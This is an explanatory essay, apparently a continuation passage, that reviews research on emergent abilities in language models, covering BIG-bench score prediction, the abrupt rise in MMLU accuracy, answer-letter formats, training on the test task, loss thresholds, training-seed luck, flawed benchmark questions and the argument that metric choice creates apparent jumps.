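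Wei and colleagues looked for a pattern using the keywords that each task's creators supplied. Analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic. Visual reasoning had the most flat tasks, 8 out of 13, as one might expect of models trained on text. But most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, and they saw no clear trend overall, so a forecaster could not have used a task's subject to predict when performance on it would start to rise.

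An average over these tasks could still be smooth. With 210 equally weighted tasks, a 50-point jump on one task moves the average by 0.24 points. If all 67 emergent tasks jumped that far, they would add 16 points, but not all at once. Modified arithmetic rose at about 2 × 10²² FLOP with GPT-3, while other tasks rose only with PaLM, whose largest version used about a hundred times as much compute. The lists give only the model family with which each task first rose, so they can't show how evenly the thresholds are spread across that range of compute. They are consistent with scattered thresholds but don't test that explanation.

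### Filling gaps in the record

Ye and colleagues asked how well a statistical model could predict individual BIG-bench scores. Each of their 56,143 records contains a model's family and size, the subtask, the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, one, two, three or five) and the score. In the basic test, they trained their predictors on a random 80% of the records and tested them on another 10%. The two best predictors, a small neural network and a method that combines many decision trees, both reached an R² above 0.95, with a typical error of about five points.

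This tests how well the predictor fills gaps, not how well it extrapolates. Each pairing of a model and a subtask has 3.5 records on average. When the predictor estimated a model's score with two worked examples, its training data therefore nearly always included the same model's score on the same subtask with a different number of examples. The data usually also included larger and smaller models from the same family. A forecaster predicting the scores of a model that hasn't been trained yet has none of that model's scores to work from.

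Predicting which subtasks are easy also raises the R² over all the records. A simple baseline, which adds an adjustment for each model to an adjustment for each subtask and prompt setting, reached 0.71. To see how well the predictors captured differences within a subtask, Ye and colleagues also correlated predicted and actual scores for each subtask separately. The correlation averaged 0.82 for the neural network.

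The basic test explains why emergent tasks seemed almost as predictable as the others, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.95. Modified arithmetic was among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues think that the predictor's training data included the jump in other models, or with other numbers of worked examples, and that the predictor extended this pattern to new cases. Such predictions are useful for deciding which tests to run on an existing model, but they require that some model has already made the jump.

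In a harder test, the researchers held out whole combinations of model families and tasks. For example, the predictor might be trained on PaLM's scores on some subtasks and other families' scores on the rest, then tested on PaLM's scores on those remaining subtasks. R² fell to 0.86, the typical error rose to 8.4 points, and the average correlation within subtasks fell to 0.62. Even in this test, each family and each subtask appeared somewhere in the training data.

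Some of the held-out results also had close counterparts in the training data. Two of the six model "families" are Google's BIG-G models with different settings for choosing words, and many subtasks differ only in details, such as the number of digits in a sum. In a related test, Ye and colleagues held out single pairings of a family and a subtask. They found that predictions were more accurate when the training data included a similar family or subtask. Wrong predictions were often too high, and some showed a jump in performance that did not occur.

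Scores on different subtasks are related, so a small subset can predict the rest, but the choice of subset matters. Ye and colleagues looked for the subsets that best predicted a new model family's scores on the remaining subtasks. Eight well-chosen subtasks, or 16 random ones, did as well as the 24 in BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks. In one comparison, based on scores predicted from BIG-bench Hard, a BIG-G model with two billion parameters beat a version of GPT-3 on 20% of subtasks and lost on 10%. On the full benchmark, it won on 14% and lost on 30%. An average over a subset can therefore rank the wrong model higher, even if that average rises smoothly with scale.

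Ye and colleagues report their most important result for forecasting in an appendix. They removed every record of the largest GPT-3 and predicted its scores from the remaining data, with an R² of 0.70 and a typical error of 13 points. For the largest PaLM, R² was only 0.15 and the typical error was 27 points. A forecaster who already knew the model's true average and predicted it for every subtask would get an R² of zero, so the PaLM predictions were little better than that. Predicting scores with three worked examples from scores with fewer examples was much easier, with an R² of 0.93.

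Adding a tenth of the largest PaLM's records to the training data raised the predictor's R² from 0.15 to 0.68. All these figures are for single subtasks, so they don't show how far off a forecast of the average would have been. Independent errors would mostly cancel in the average, but a general tendency to predict scores that are too high would remain.

### Do past gains predict the next ones?

A simpler test of extrapolation is whether tasks that have just improved quickly keep improving quickly. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with published scores. For each BIG-bench task, it compares the gain from a small version of Gopher to the 7-billion-parameter version with the gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter version. The correlation was about zero, as it was for the subjects in MMLU and when the second step was from Gopher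 to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from the smallest to the middle version accounted for only 4% of the variation in the gain from the middle to the largest.

None of this conflicts with a smooth average, which depends on the total improvement across tasks at each step, not on which tasks improve. It is also compatible with the high R² in Ye and colleagues' basic test, because a task's other scores can predict its level well even if its last gain does not help predict its next one.

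Many readers replied that the data were too noisy. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question task, its score has a sampling error of about five points, and the difference between two such models' scores has an error of about seven. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point would also change its scores.

The author answered that pure noise should give a negative correlation, not zero. The middle model's score counts towards both gains, with opposite signs. If that model happens to do unusually well on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Suppose that each task improves by the same amount at both steps, that this amount varies between tasks with standard deviation g, and that every score has an independent error with standard deviation s. Then

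correlation between gains = (g² − s²) / (g² + 2s²)

With no real differences between tasks (g = 0), the correlation is −0.5. It is zero only if g and s are equal. The author simulated 60 tasks with different amounts of noise and concluded that a correlation of exactly zero would be unusual, let alone several. The correlation was negative among Gopher's smallest versions, where added size may not have helped much and the differences between models were mostly noise.

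This answer is right about pure noise, but it doesn't rule out noise as a large part of the explanation. With 60 tasks, a measured correlation is uncertain by about 0.13, so any value of g between roughly 0.6 and 1.4 times s could easily give a correlation that looks like zero. One reader made the similar point that a correlation near zero implies some signal, just enough to offset the noise.

The formula also assumes that both steps are alike. Another reader doubted this for Gopher, since the improvement from 7 to 280 billion parameters was much larger than the noise. Suppose the two smaller models are both guessing, with errors of three points, and the gains at the second step vary between tasks by 20 points. The first gain is then pure noise, and the correlation is only −0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 60 tasks. This explains the result more simply than an exact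 balance of signal and noise does.

Other replies were about the scale of the scores. A nearly solved task can't gain many more points, however good the next model is. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors but counts half as much as a rise from 45% to 55%. Several readers suggested using the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. The author tried this for Gopher and again found a correlation of about zero, though one reader thought PaLM's scores looked positively correlated on such a scale.

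Changing the scale doesn't remove the effect of S-shaped curves, which several readers thought could explain the result. One of them divided each curve into three stages: near chance, rising, and on a plateau. Two successive gains are both large only if the middle model is partway up the rise. This seldom happens if the rise is short compared with the gap in compute between models, so the correlation should then be close to zero even if every curve is perfectly regular. The gap was large for Gopher, whose 280-billion-parameter model used 43 times the compute of its 7-billion-parameter model.

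The objection about sample size is harder to answer. The Gopher comparison covered about 60 tasks but only three models. One reader argued that the sample size was really one, because a quirk of one model could affect many tasks at once. Splitting the tasks into single questions would give thousands of data points but no information about other models. The author replied that the division into tasks isn't arbitrary, since questions within a task resemble each other, but this doesn't add more models. A better test would follow each task across many models at closely spaced amounts of compute. Ruan and colleagues later used many more models and predicted performance on emergent BIG-bench tasks from scores on other benchmarks.

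## The MMLU average: a case where averaging did not smooth

The MMLU average itself jumped, which is why Wei and colleagues counted it as emergent. In three model families, it stayed near chance up to about 10²² FLOP and was far higher in each family's largest model.

| Family | Largest model near chance (parameters) | Next size up (parameters) | Increase in compute | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
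| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43 times | 60% |
| Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66 times | 67.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tested three smaller sizes of GPT-3, from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, which scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gopher stayed under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters. Chinchilla's score comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model.

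Ganguli and colleagues present the Gopher result as a specific capability that appears abruptly. They argue that such jumps can coexist with smooth general progress for the same reason that daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages. But an MMLU score is already an average over 57 subjects and about 14,000 questions, so it corresponds to a seasonal average in this analogy, and the fact that averaging did not smooth out the jump still needs an explanation.

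The rise may be less abrupt than it looks, because none of the three families has a model inside the gap. If the gains are spread evenly over the gap, they come to 16 to 23 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than the 30 points that the hypothetical benchmark with widely scattered thresholds reached at its steepest. If every question flipped at its own threshold, a spread in thresholds of about 0.7 orders of magnitude would reproduce GPT-3's last two scores. So would a spread of 0.2, if the 13-billion-parameter model's extra point above 25% is noise. The scores show that very few thresholds lie below 10²² FLOP, but not how tightly the thresholds cluster.

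### The same gap for every subject group

Wei and colleagues also plotted Gopher's and Chinchilla's scores separately for each of MMLU's four subject groups: humanities, social science, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and other subjects. The curves had a similar shape in all four groups, near chance at 7 billion parameters and well above it at the largest size. GPT-3 shows the same pattern, with the 13-billion-parameter version scoring between 24% and 27% on every group and the largest version scoring 50.4% on social science, 48.8% on other subjects, 40.8% on humanities and 36.7% on STEM.

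The groups' thresholds therefore lie in the same gap, although a gap of 14 to 66 times in compute leaves room for them to differ. Individual subjects do differ. The largest GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, which is about chance level. Chinchilla, trained with about the same compute as Gopher, scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law, but did worse than Gopher in four others (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). So the subjects did not all become easy at once, but almost none of them showed any progress before 10²² FLOP, even those in which the largest models scored well.

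### Answering with a letter

All 57 subjects use the same multiple-choice format. To get a question right, a model has to know the answer and pick the letter next to it. A model that can't match answers to letters scores 25% no matter how much it knows.

Let K be the share of questions to which a model knows the answer, and F the share of those for which it can find the right letter. If it guesses on all the others, then

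accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × K × F

Suppose that K grows by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, and that the letter skill appears all at once between the third and fourth models:

| Model | K | F | Score with letters | Score if letters were not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 55% | 55% |
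| 5 | 50% | 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Knowledge grows steadily here, but the average jumps by 30 points. Adding more subjects would not smooth the jump, because F multiplies all of them. Parity tasks with a shared component would behave the same way.

There is direct evidence that small models lack the letter skill. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested the Chinchilla family on artificial questions that require no knowledge, because the model only has to say which of four options is equal to a given token. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did well. The smaller models had the same loss as a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of one quarter. They had learned that the answer should be A, B, C or D, but not how to choose. The largest model used mostly the same internal components to answer these questions and those in MMLU.

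The best-controlled test keeps the questions and changes only the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this in *Training on the Test Task*, using 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In their cloze evaluation, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option whose full text it assigns the highest probability. MMLU scores rose more smoothly and predictably with compute in this format, even though the metric was still accuracy. They also added lettered options to two benchmarks that normally use cloze scoring, ARC Challenge (grade-school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). Both then showed the same sort of abrupt improvement as MMLU.

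UnifiedQA, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested alongside GPT-3, fits this account too. Its developers had fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on other question-answering datasets. Its answer is taken to be the option that overlaps most with the text it writes, so it doesn't need to pick a letter. The smallest version, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 48.9%, five points more than a GPT-3 with 16 times as many parameters, but the two models also differ in other ways, including architecture and training data.

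Models don't always learn the letter skill so late. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able, during training, to answer factual questions in different formats. It could complete a sentence at 70,000 steps, answer open questions at 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions at 99,000. For a model of fixed size, multiple choice therefore took only 1.4 times as much compute as sentence completion, a difference that would hardly be visible on a plot of different model sizes. A negated form of multiple choice took until 868,000 steps. The delay before a model can show what it knows in a given format evidently depends on the format and on the training text.

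### Giving every model the same practice

If unfamiliarity with the task holds the scores down, practice should raise them without much new knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this too. They were originally interested in why newer models do better than older ones with the same compute, and fitted the following formula to the scores:

A = 0.25 + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here A is accuracy and C is training compute. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

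Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the newer models had had more practice with this kind of test. Around that time, developers began to mix instructions and question-answer pairs into the pretraining text, or to choose the text by how well it raised benchmark scores. They call this training on the test task, to distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves. To make the comparison fair, they fine-tuned each of the 56 models for three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Older models often rose from chance to well above it, while newer ones gained little, and afterwards the two groups did not differ significantly.

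For the shape of the MMLU curve, the relevant test used only the older models and measured them repeatedly during fine-tuning:

| | Before | After 64,000 practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at which scores leave chance | about 10²² FLOP | about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| R² of a straight line in log compute | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 17, from the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of one with 410 million. Above the new threshold, the average rose steadily. Every Pythia model scored at chance without practice, so their MMLU scores gave no evidence of whether making them larger helped. With practice, they followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, two later families that had probably seen far more questions of this kind. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also fine-tuned on MMLU, using checkpoints (copies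 saved during training) of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite it as finding a similar shift.

The practice questions are unlikely to have supplied the knowledge for 57 subjects, because the whole set contains only about 30 million tokens, 0.01% of what GPT-3 trained on. If they had, the result would be weaker evidence about format. Fine-tuning on the set also helped on ARC and HellaSwag, removing the newer models' advantage on the lettered versions of both, so it matters more that practice material resembles the task than that it covers the subject.

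Practice also lowered the threshold on GSM8K, where a model has to work out a number instead of choosing a letter. The letter skill is therefore probably one case of a broader problem. A test measures knowledge through some procedure, and models that haven't learned the procedure all score equally badly, however much they know. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving models the same task training before every benchmark comparison. This would make averages easier to extrapolate, but they would then describe what a model can do after practice. A forecaster predicting the score of an unpractised model would still have to predict when it will learn the procedure.

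### A threshold in pretraining loss

Training compute is only an indirect measure of how much a model has learned, so the flat stretch might depend on the horizontal axis used. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on 12 benchmarks.

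On eight of these, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, accuracy stayed around 25% until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. All three model sizes followed the same curve, so a small model with long training scored about the same as a large one with short training if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, all stayed close to chance on MMLU.

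The checkpoints cover the part of the curve that is missing for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, and they show the average bending upward rather than jumping. Under Kaplan's power law, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes almost seven times as much compute, so a rise that is gradual as a function of loss can easily fall between two released models.

Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, and the bend remained. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model that gives every option a probability of one quarter gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and no model beat this until its loss fell to about 2.2. The early improvement came from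 models becoming less confident in wrong answers rather than finding right ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also saw the Brier score improve sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

Two of Du and colleagues' comparisons count against the letter explanation. RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about a given article, has a prompt format similar to MMLU's, yet scores on it improved smoothly from the start. Scores on GSM8K, which has no answer options, began to improve at about the same loss as MMLU scores, as did scores on a Chinese examination benchmark and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty, because MMLU requires broad knowledge at examination level, while the answers to RACE questions are in the article.

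Difficulty alone can't explain why grade-school science questions also show a sudden rise when their answer choices are lettered. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the format of the same questions, so their evidence is stronger than a comparison of RACE and MMLU, which differ in many ways besides difficulty. But the GSM8K result suggests that tasks can share a threshold without sharing a format. Both explanations may be partly right. The questions may be too hard for small models to answer many of them in any format, and the lettered format may hide some of the ability they have.

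A threshold in loss is more useful to a forecaster than one in compute because loss is predictable. However, the value of 2.2 does not apply to other developers' models. As Du and colleagues point out, loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Each developer would therefore have to find the threshold for its own models, and would need a model with a loss below it to do so.

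### Luck in training

All these plots show one training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what would happen if developers repeated the runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Repeating the full training of a large model would cost too much, so they used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

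With 5% practice questions in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not produce a valid answer. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or above. At 10%, copies trained on the same data with the same settings split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. The larger model did not split this way at 10%, and every copy scored around chance or better. The smaller model's two groups also appeared in the continuous loss on the MMLU answers, while the loss on ordinary text varied smoothly from copy to copy.

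If training runs either succeed or fail, a gradual change in the chance of success can produce a jump in scores. Suppose a successful run scores 60%, a failed one scores 25%, and the chance of success at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The mean over many runs rises evenly: 28.5%, 35.5%, 42.5%, 49.5% and 56.5%. A developer who trains one model of each size might see 25%, 25%, 60%, 60% and 60%, and would conclude that the third size is the threshold. Averaging over subjects doesn't remove the jump, because the errors are very strongly correlated across subjects.

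Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small networks they trained from scratch to add long numbers, with 200 seeds for each size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. But a mean over seeds can also jump. In a test of English grammar, the mean rose from near zero to about 80% when a tenth of the training sentences favored the correct rule.

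This is a good reason to distrust the exact position of a jump in a single series of models, but it explains the MMLU record less convincingly. The Qwen copies differed in whether they gave a valid answer, but GPT-3's smaller versions could not fail that way because Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the four letters. If luck played a large part near the threshold, some small models should also have succeeded early, but three families stayed near chance up to about 10²² FLOP, and none of Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models clearly rose above it. Their three larger models, which were separate runs, rose above chance at about the same loss.

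### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Errors in the questions also affect the top of the MMLU curve. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error, such as a wrong answer key, unclear wording or more than one correct option. The sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, and the estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%.

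A model that knew everything, and agreed with the key on a quarter of the flawed questions, would therefore score about 95%. A sigmoid fit depends on the assumed maximum score. A model at 88% has covered 84% of the distance from chance to 100%, but 90% of the distance from chance to 95%. Assuming a maximum of 100% makes the slowdown near the top look like a limit of the models, when flawed questions cause part of it.

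The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and about 30 of them had the wrong answer marked as correct. Ten leading models from 2023 and 2024 all scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. A forecaster looking at the uncorrected scores would have seen a plateau caused by the flawed questions.

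In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers, including the wrong ones. That is plausible where the official answer is wrong, but models can work out the expected answer to some flawed questions without having memorised it. Many law questions, for example, don't state that US law applies, but most models would assume it anyway.

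Memorised answers would raise the top of the curve by different amounts for different models. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) looked for leaked questions by checking whether models could reproduce the wording of the answer options. They removed every question that at least one model seemed to have seen and also answered correctly. This eliminated 6,547 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions (46.6%), compared with 0.4% of HellaSwag. Every model's score fell, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

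The 46.6% is probably too high. The method flags a question if a model reproduces even one of the four options, and questions on moral scenarios all use the same few options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong", which a model can easily guess. The fall in scores also proves little, because removing questions that models got right is bound to lower their accuracy. When Hidayat and colleagues removed all the flagged questions, including those that models got wrong, some scores went up. Seeing a question does not guarantee that a model will answer it correctly. One DeepSeek model got only 39% of its flagged questions right.

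Leakage also doesn't seem to be the main reason newer models score higher on MMLU for the same compute. If they had memorised the answers, they should keep some of their advantage in the cloze format, which removes the answer letters, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no significant advantage there.

### More models and smaller steps

With enough models, the MMLU average looks much like a sigmoid. It is flat at first, then rises, then flattens near the top. The 56 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested fill the gap between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and a flat line joined to a rising line fits their scores with an R² above 0.9. Du and colleagues' checkpoints show the same bend within single training runs.

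Some of this smoothness comes from mixing model families. Models from different developers get different amounts of practice with the task, so they rise above chance at different amounts of compute. A curve through all of them is therefore gradual, just as an average over scattered thresholds is. A single family's scores could still rise faster than the combined curve. Du and colleagues' runs are better evidence that the rise is gradual, because they all used the same training text and architecture.

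However, a gradual rise doesn't make the average predictable from smaller models' scores. GPT-3's three smaller versions all scored close to chance, and a steep sigmoid with its midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP fits those scores about as well as one with its midpoint at 10²⁷. The largest GPT-3 would have scored well above chance on the first curve but only about at chance on the second.

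## Changing the metric instead of averaging over tasks

Averaging over more subjects would not have made the smaller GPT-3 models' MMLU scores easier to extrapolate, but scoring each answer on a finer scale might have. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% does better than one that gives it 20%, even if both pick a wrong option.

Averaging over tasks and changing the metric can both make a jump disappear from a plot. Averaging leaves each task's curve unchanged, and the average is smooth if the tasks jump at different amounts of compute. A finer metric changes the curve for an individual task, and the new curve is smooth only if the models were already improving gradually in a way that the old metric didn't measure.

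### Answers with several parts

Exact match, a common score for written answers, gives credit only if every part of the answer is right. Suppose an answer has k parts, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each part right independently with probability s. The whole answer is then right with probability s^k. With k = 10, raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the score from 11% to 60%.

| Chance of getting each part right (s) | Exact match, 3 parts | Exact match, 10 parts |
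|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |

From each row to the next, s rises by 15 points, but the score for ten parts rises by about 1, 9 and then 49 points. Real errors are not independent. If a model always got either all ten parts right or all ten wrong, its score would equal s, so real scores usually lie between s^k and s.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combined this formula with a power law for the loss. If the loss on each token of the answer is (c/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants, then s = e^(−(c/N)^α) and

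exact match = s^k = e^(−k(c/N)^α)

Multiplying the loss by k has the same effect as multiplying c by k^(1/α). On a logarithmic axis of model size, the curve for a k-part answer therefore has the same shape as the curve for a one-part answer, but is shifted to the right by a factor of k^(1/α). In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive the same factor for this delay. The curve for short answers looks more gradual in most plots because even the smallest model is already partway up it.

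This shift is another possible reason for scattered thresholds. Scores on tasks that use the same skill but require answers of different lengths would rise at different model sizes. With α = 0.9, scores on a task with ten-part answers would rise at 13 times the model size of a task with one-part answers, and scores on a task with 30-part answers at 44 times. The average over such tasks would be much smoother than the curve for any one of them.

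Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(−ln(score)) = constant − α × ln N

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition come close to this line. Berti and colleagues report 1% for the version with 6.7 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. A line through the two smaller models predicts 79% for the largest. This prediction was calculated in hindsight, and the rounding of the two low scores alone would allow anything from about 68% to 88%. Still, the apparent jump in the raw scores looks like steady progress on this scale.

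The slope of that line gives α ≈ 0.9, while Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of only about 0.076 for how the loss on ordinary text falls with the number of parameters. So the formula explains how steady progress on each token can look abrupt, but not why the loss on arithmetic fell so much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. A model's error rate per token may fall smoothly with scale while a nonlinear score, such as exact match, or a discontinuous one, such as multiple-choice accuracy, jumps. The jump also looks sharper when the test has too few questions to measure the low scores of small models, or when the plot includes too few large models.

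They tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. On answers with four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. This is roughly k(1 − s), so it changes linearly with s. By this measure, the models improved smoothly.

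"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also kept accuracy as the score but used more test questions. A model that gets one question in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as s^k predicts for an answer of k tokens when each token has probability s of being correct.

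*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) extended this approach with a method that can detect success rates of around one in 100,000. These rates rose steadily with model size, and the double logarithm of the success rate was almost exactly a straight line. For code generation, a prediction from this line was off by 0.05%. On several other tasks, performance improved smoothly but accelerated beyond the line, so extending the usual formula from small models would have predicted scores that were too low.

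For other model families, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could only analyse published results. If the choice of metric causes the jumps, they should cluster under a few metrics. In the list of emergent BIG-bench tasks that Wei sorted by hand, jumps occurred under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and over 92% of them occurred under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other tasks use these two metrics. If nearly all of them do, most jumps would occur under these metrics whatever caused them.

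Rescoring the same task with a different metric is better evidence than averaging over tasks. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on the model's probabilities and not just on its top choice. This covered only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues point out that one of them, on Swahili-English proverbs, showed no jump in accuracy either.

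In their last test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately created jumps in image models that had not shown any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. But when they measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, it rose abruptly. Other networks classified handwritten characters with gradually improving accuracy, but appeared to jump when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

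In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim that some previously reported abilities appear to be mirages. The paper also states that nothing in it should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### A smoother score that gave no warning

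Wei and colleagues had already examined a finer score, cross-entropy loss, in an appendix to their paper on emergence. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. They plotted it next to the usual score for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped. Below about 10²² training FLOP, the usual scores stayed close to the guessing level while the loss fell on all six tasks, so the small models were changing in ways that the usual scores did not show.

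Changing the metric did not make the jumps predictable. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve had an "elbow" where the usual score jumped, after which the loss improved faster. Extending the earlier part of the curve would have missed this elbow. Wei and colleagues conclude that their analysis gives no straightforward way to predict when an ability will emerge.

On the three multiple-choice tasks, as with the Brier score on MMLU, some of the early improvement came from larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, not from progress on the task. This lowered the loss for the wrong options as well as the right ones. For example, a model that picks one of two options at random and always gives its pick a probability of 99% is right half the time, and its average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. A model that gives each option 50% is no better at identifying the right answer,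 but its loss is only 0.69. In Wei and colleagues' plots, the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together at first and separated only at a larger scale, where accuracy began to rise.

Plotting the right and wrong options separately, as Wei and colleagues did, helps distinguish such changes from real progress, but it shows only that an ability has begun to appear, not that it soon will.

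### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The s^k formula doesn't explain jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where the model only has to choose one option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which such scores become hard to predict. They tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and followed the calculation of each question's score step by step:

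1. The model assigns the right option a log-likelihood, ln p.
2. Exponentiating this gives p, the probability of the right option among everything the model could have written.
3. Dividing p by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right option's share.
4. The model gets the question right if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, they correlated the result of each step with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Exponentiating doesn't change the order of the models, so it had no effect on the rank correlations. After the third step, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75. The correlations were weaker still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

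The third step does so much damage because it brings in the wrong options. Here is a hypothetical question with four options and three models of increasing size:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Log-likelihood of the right option | −3.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.03, 0.02 |
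| Right option's share | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The log-likelihood improves by the same amount each time, but the medium model gets the question wrong because one wrong option gained more probability than the right one. In the real data, right and wrong options tended to gain probability together as compute grew. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

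The table also shows why the Brier score doesn't help. It uses the shares, so it depends on the wrong options as much as accuracy does. In the data, going from shares to Brier scores left the correlations about as weak as before. The earlier mirage paper, also by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, recommended the Brier score as a smooth alternative. This result qualifies that recommendation, because a continuous score can remove a sudden jump and still be hard to predict.

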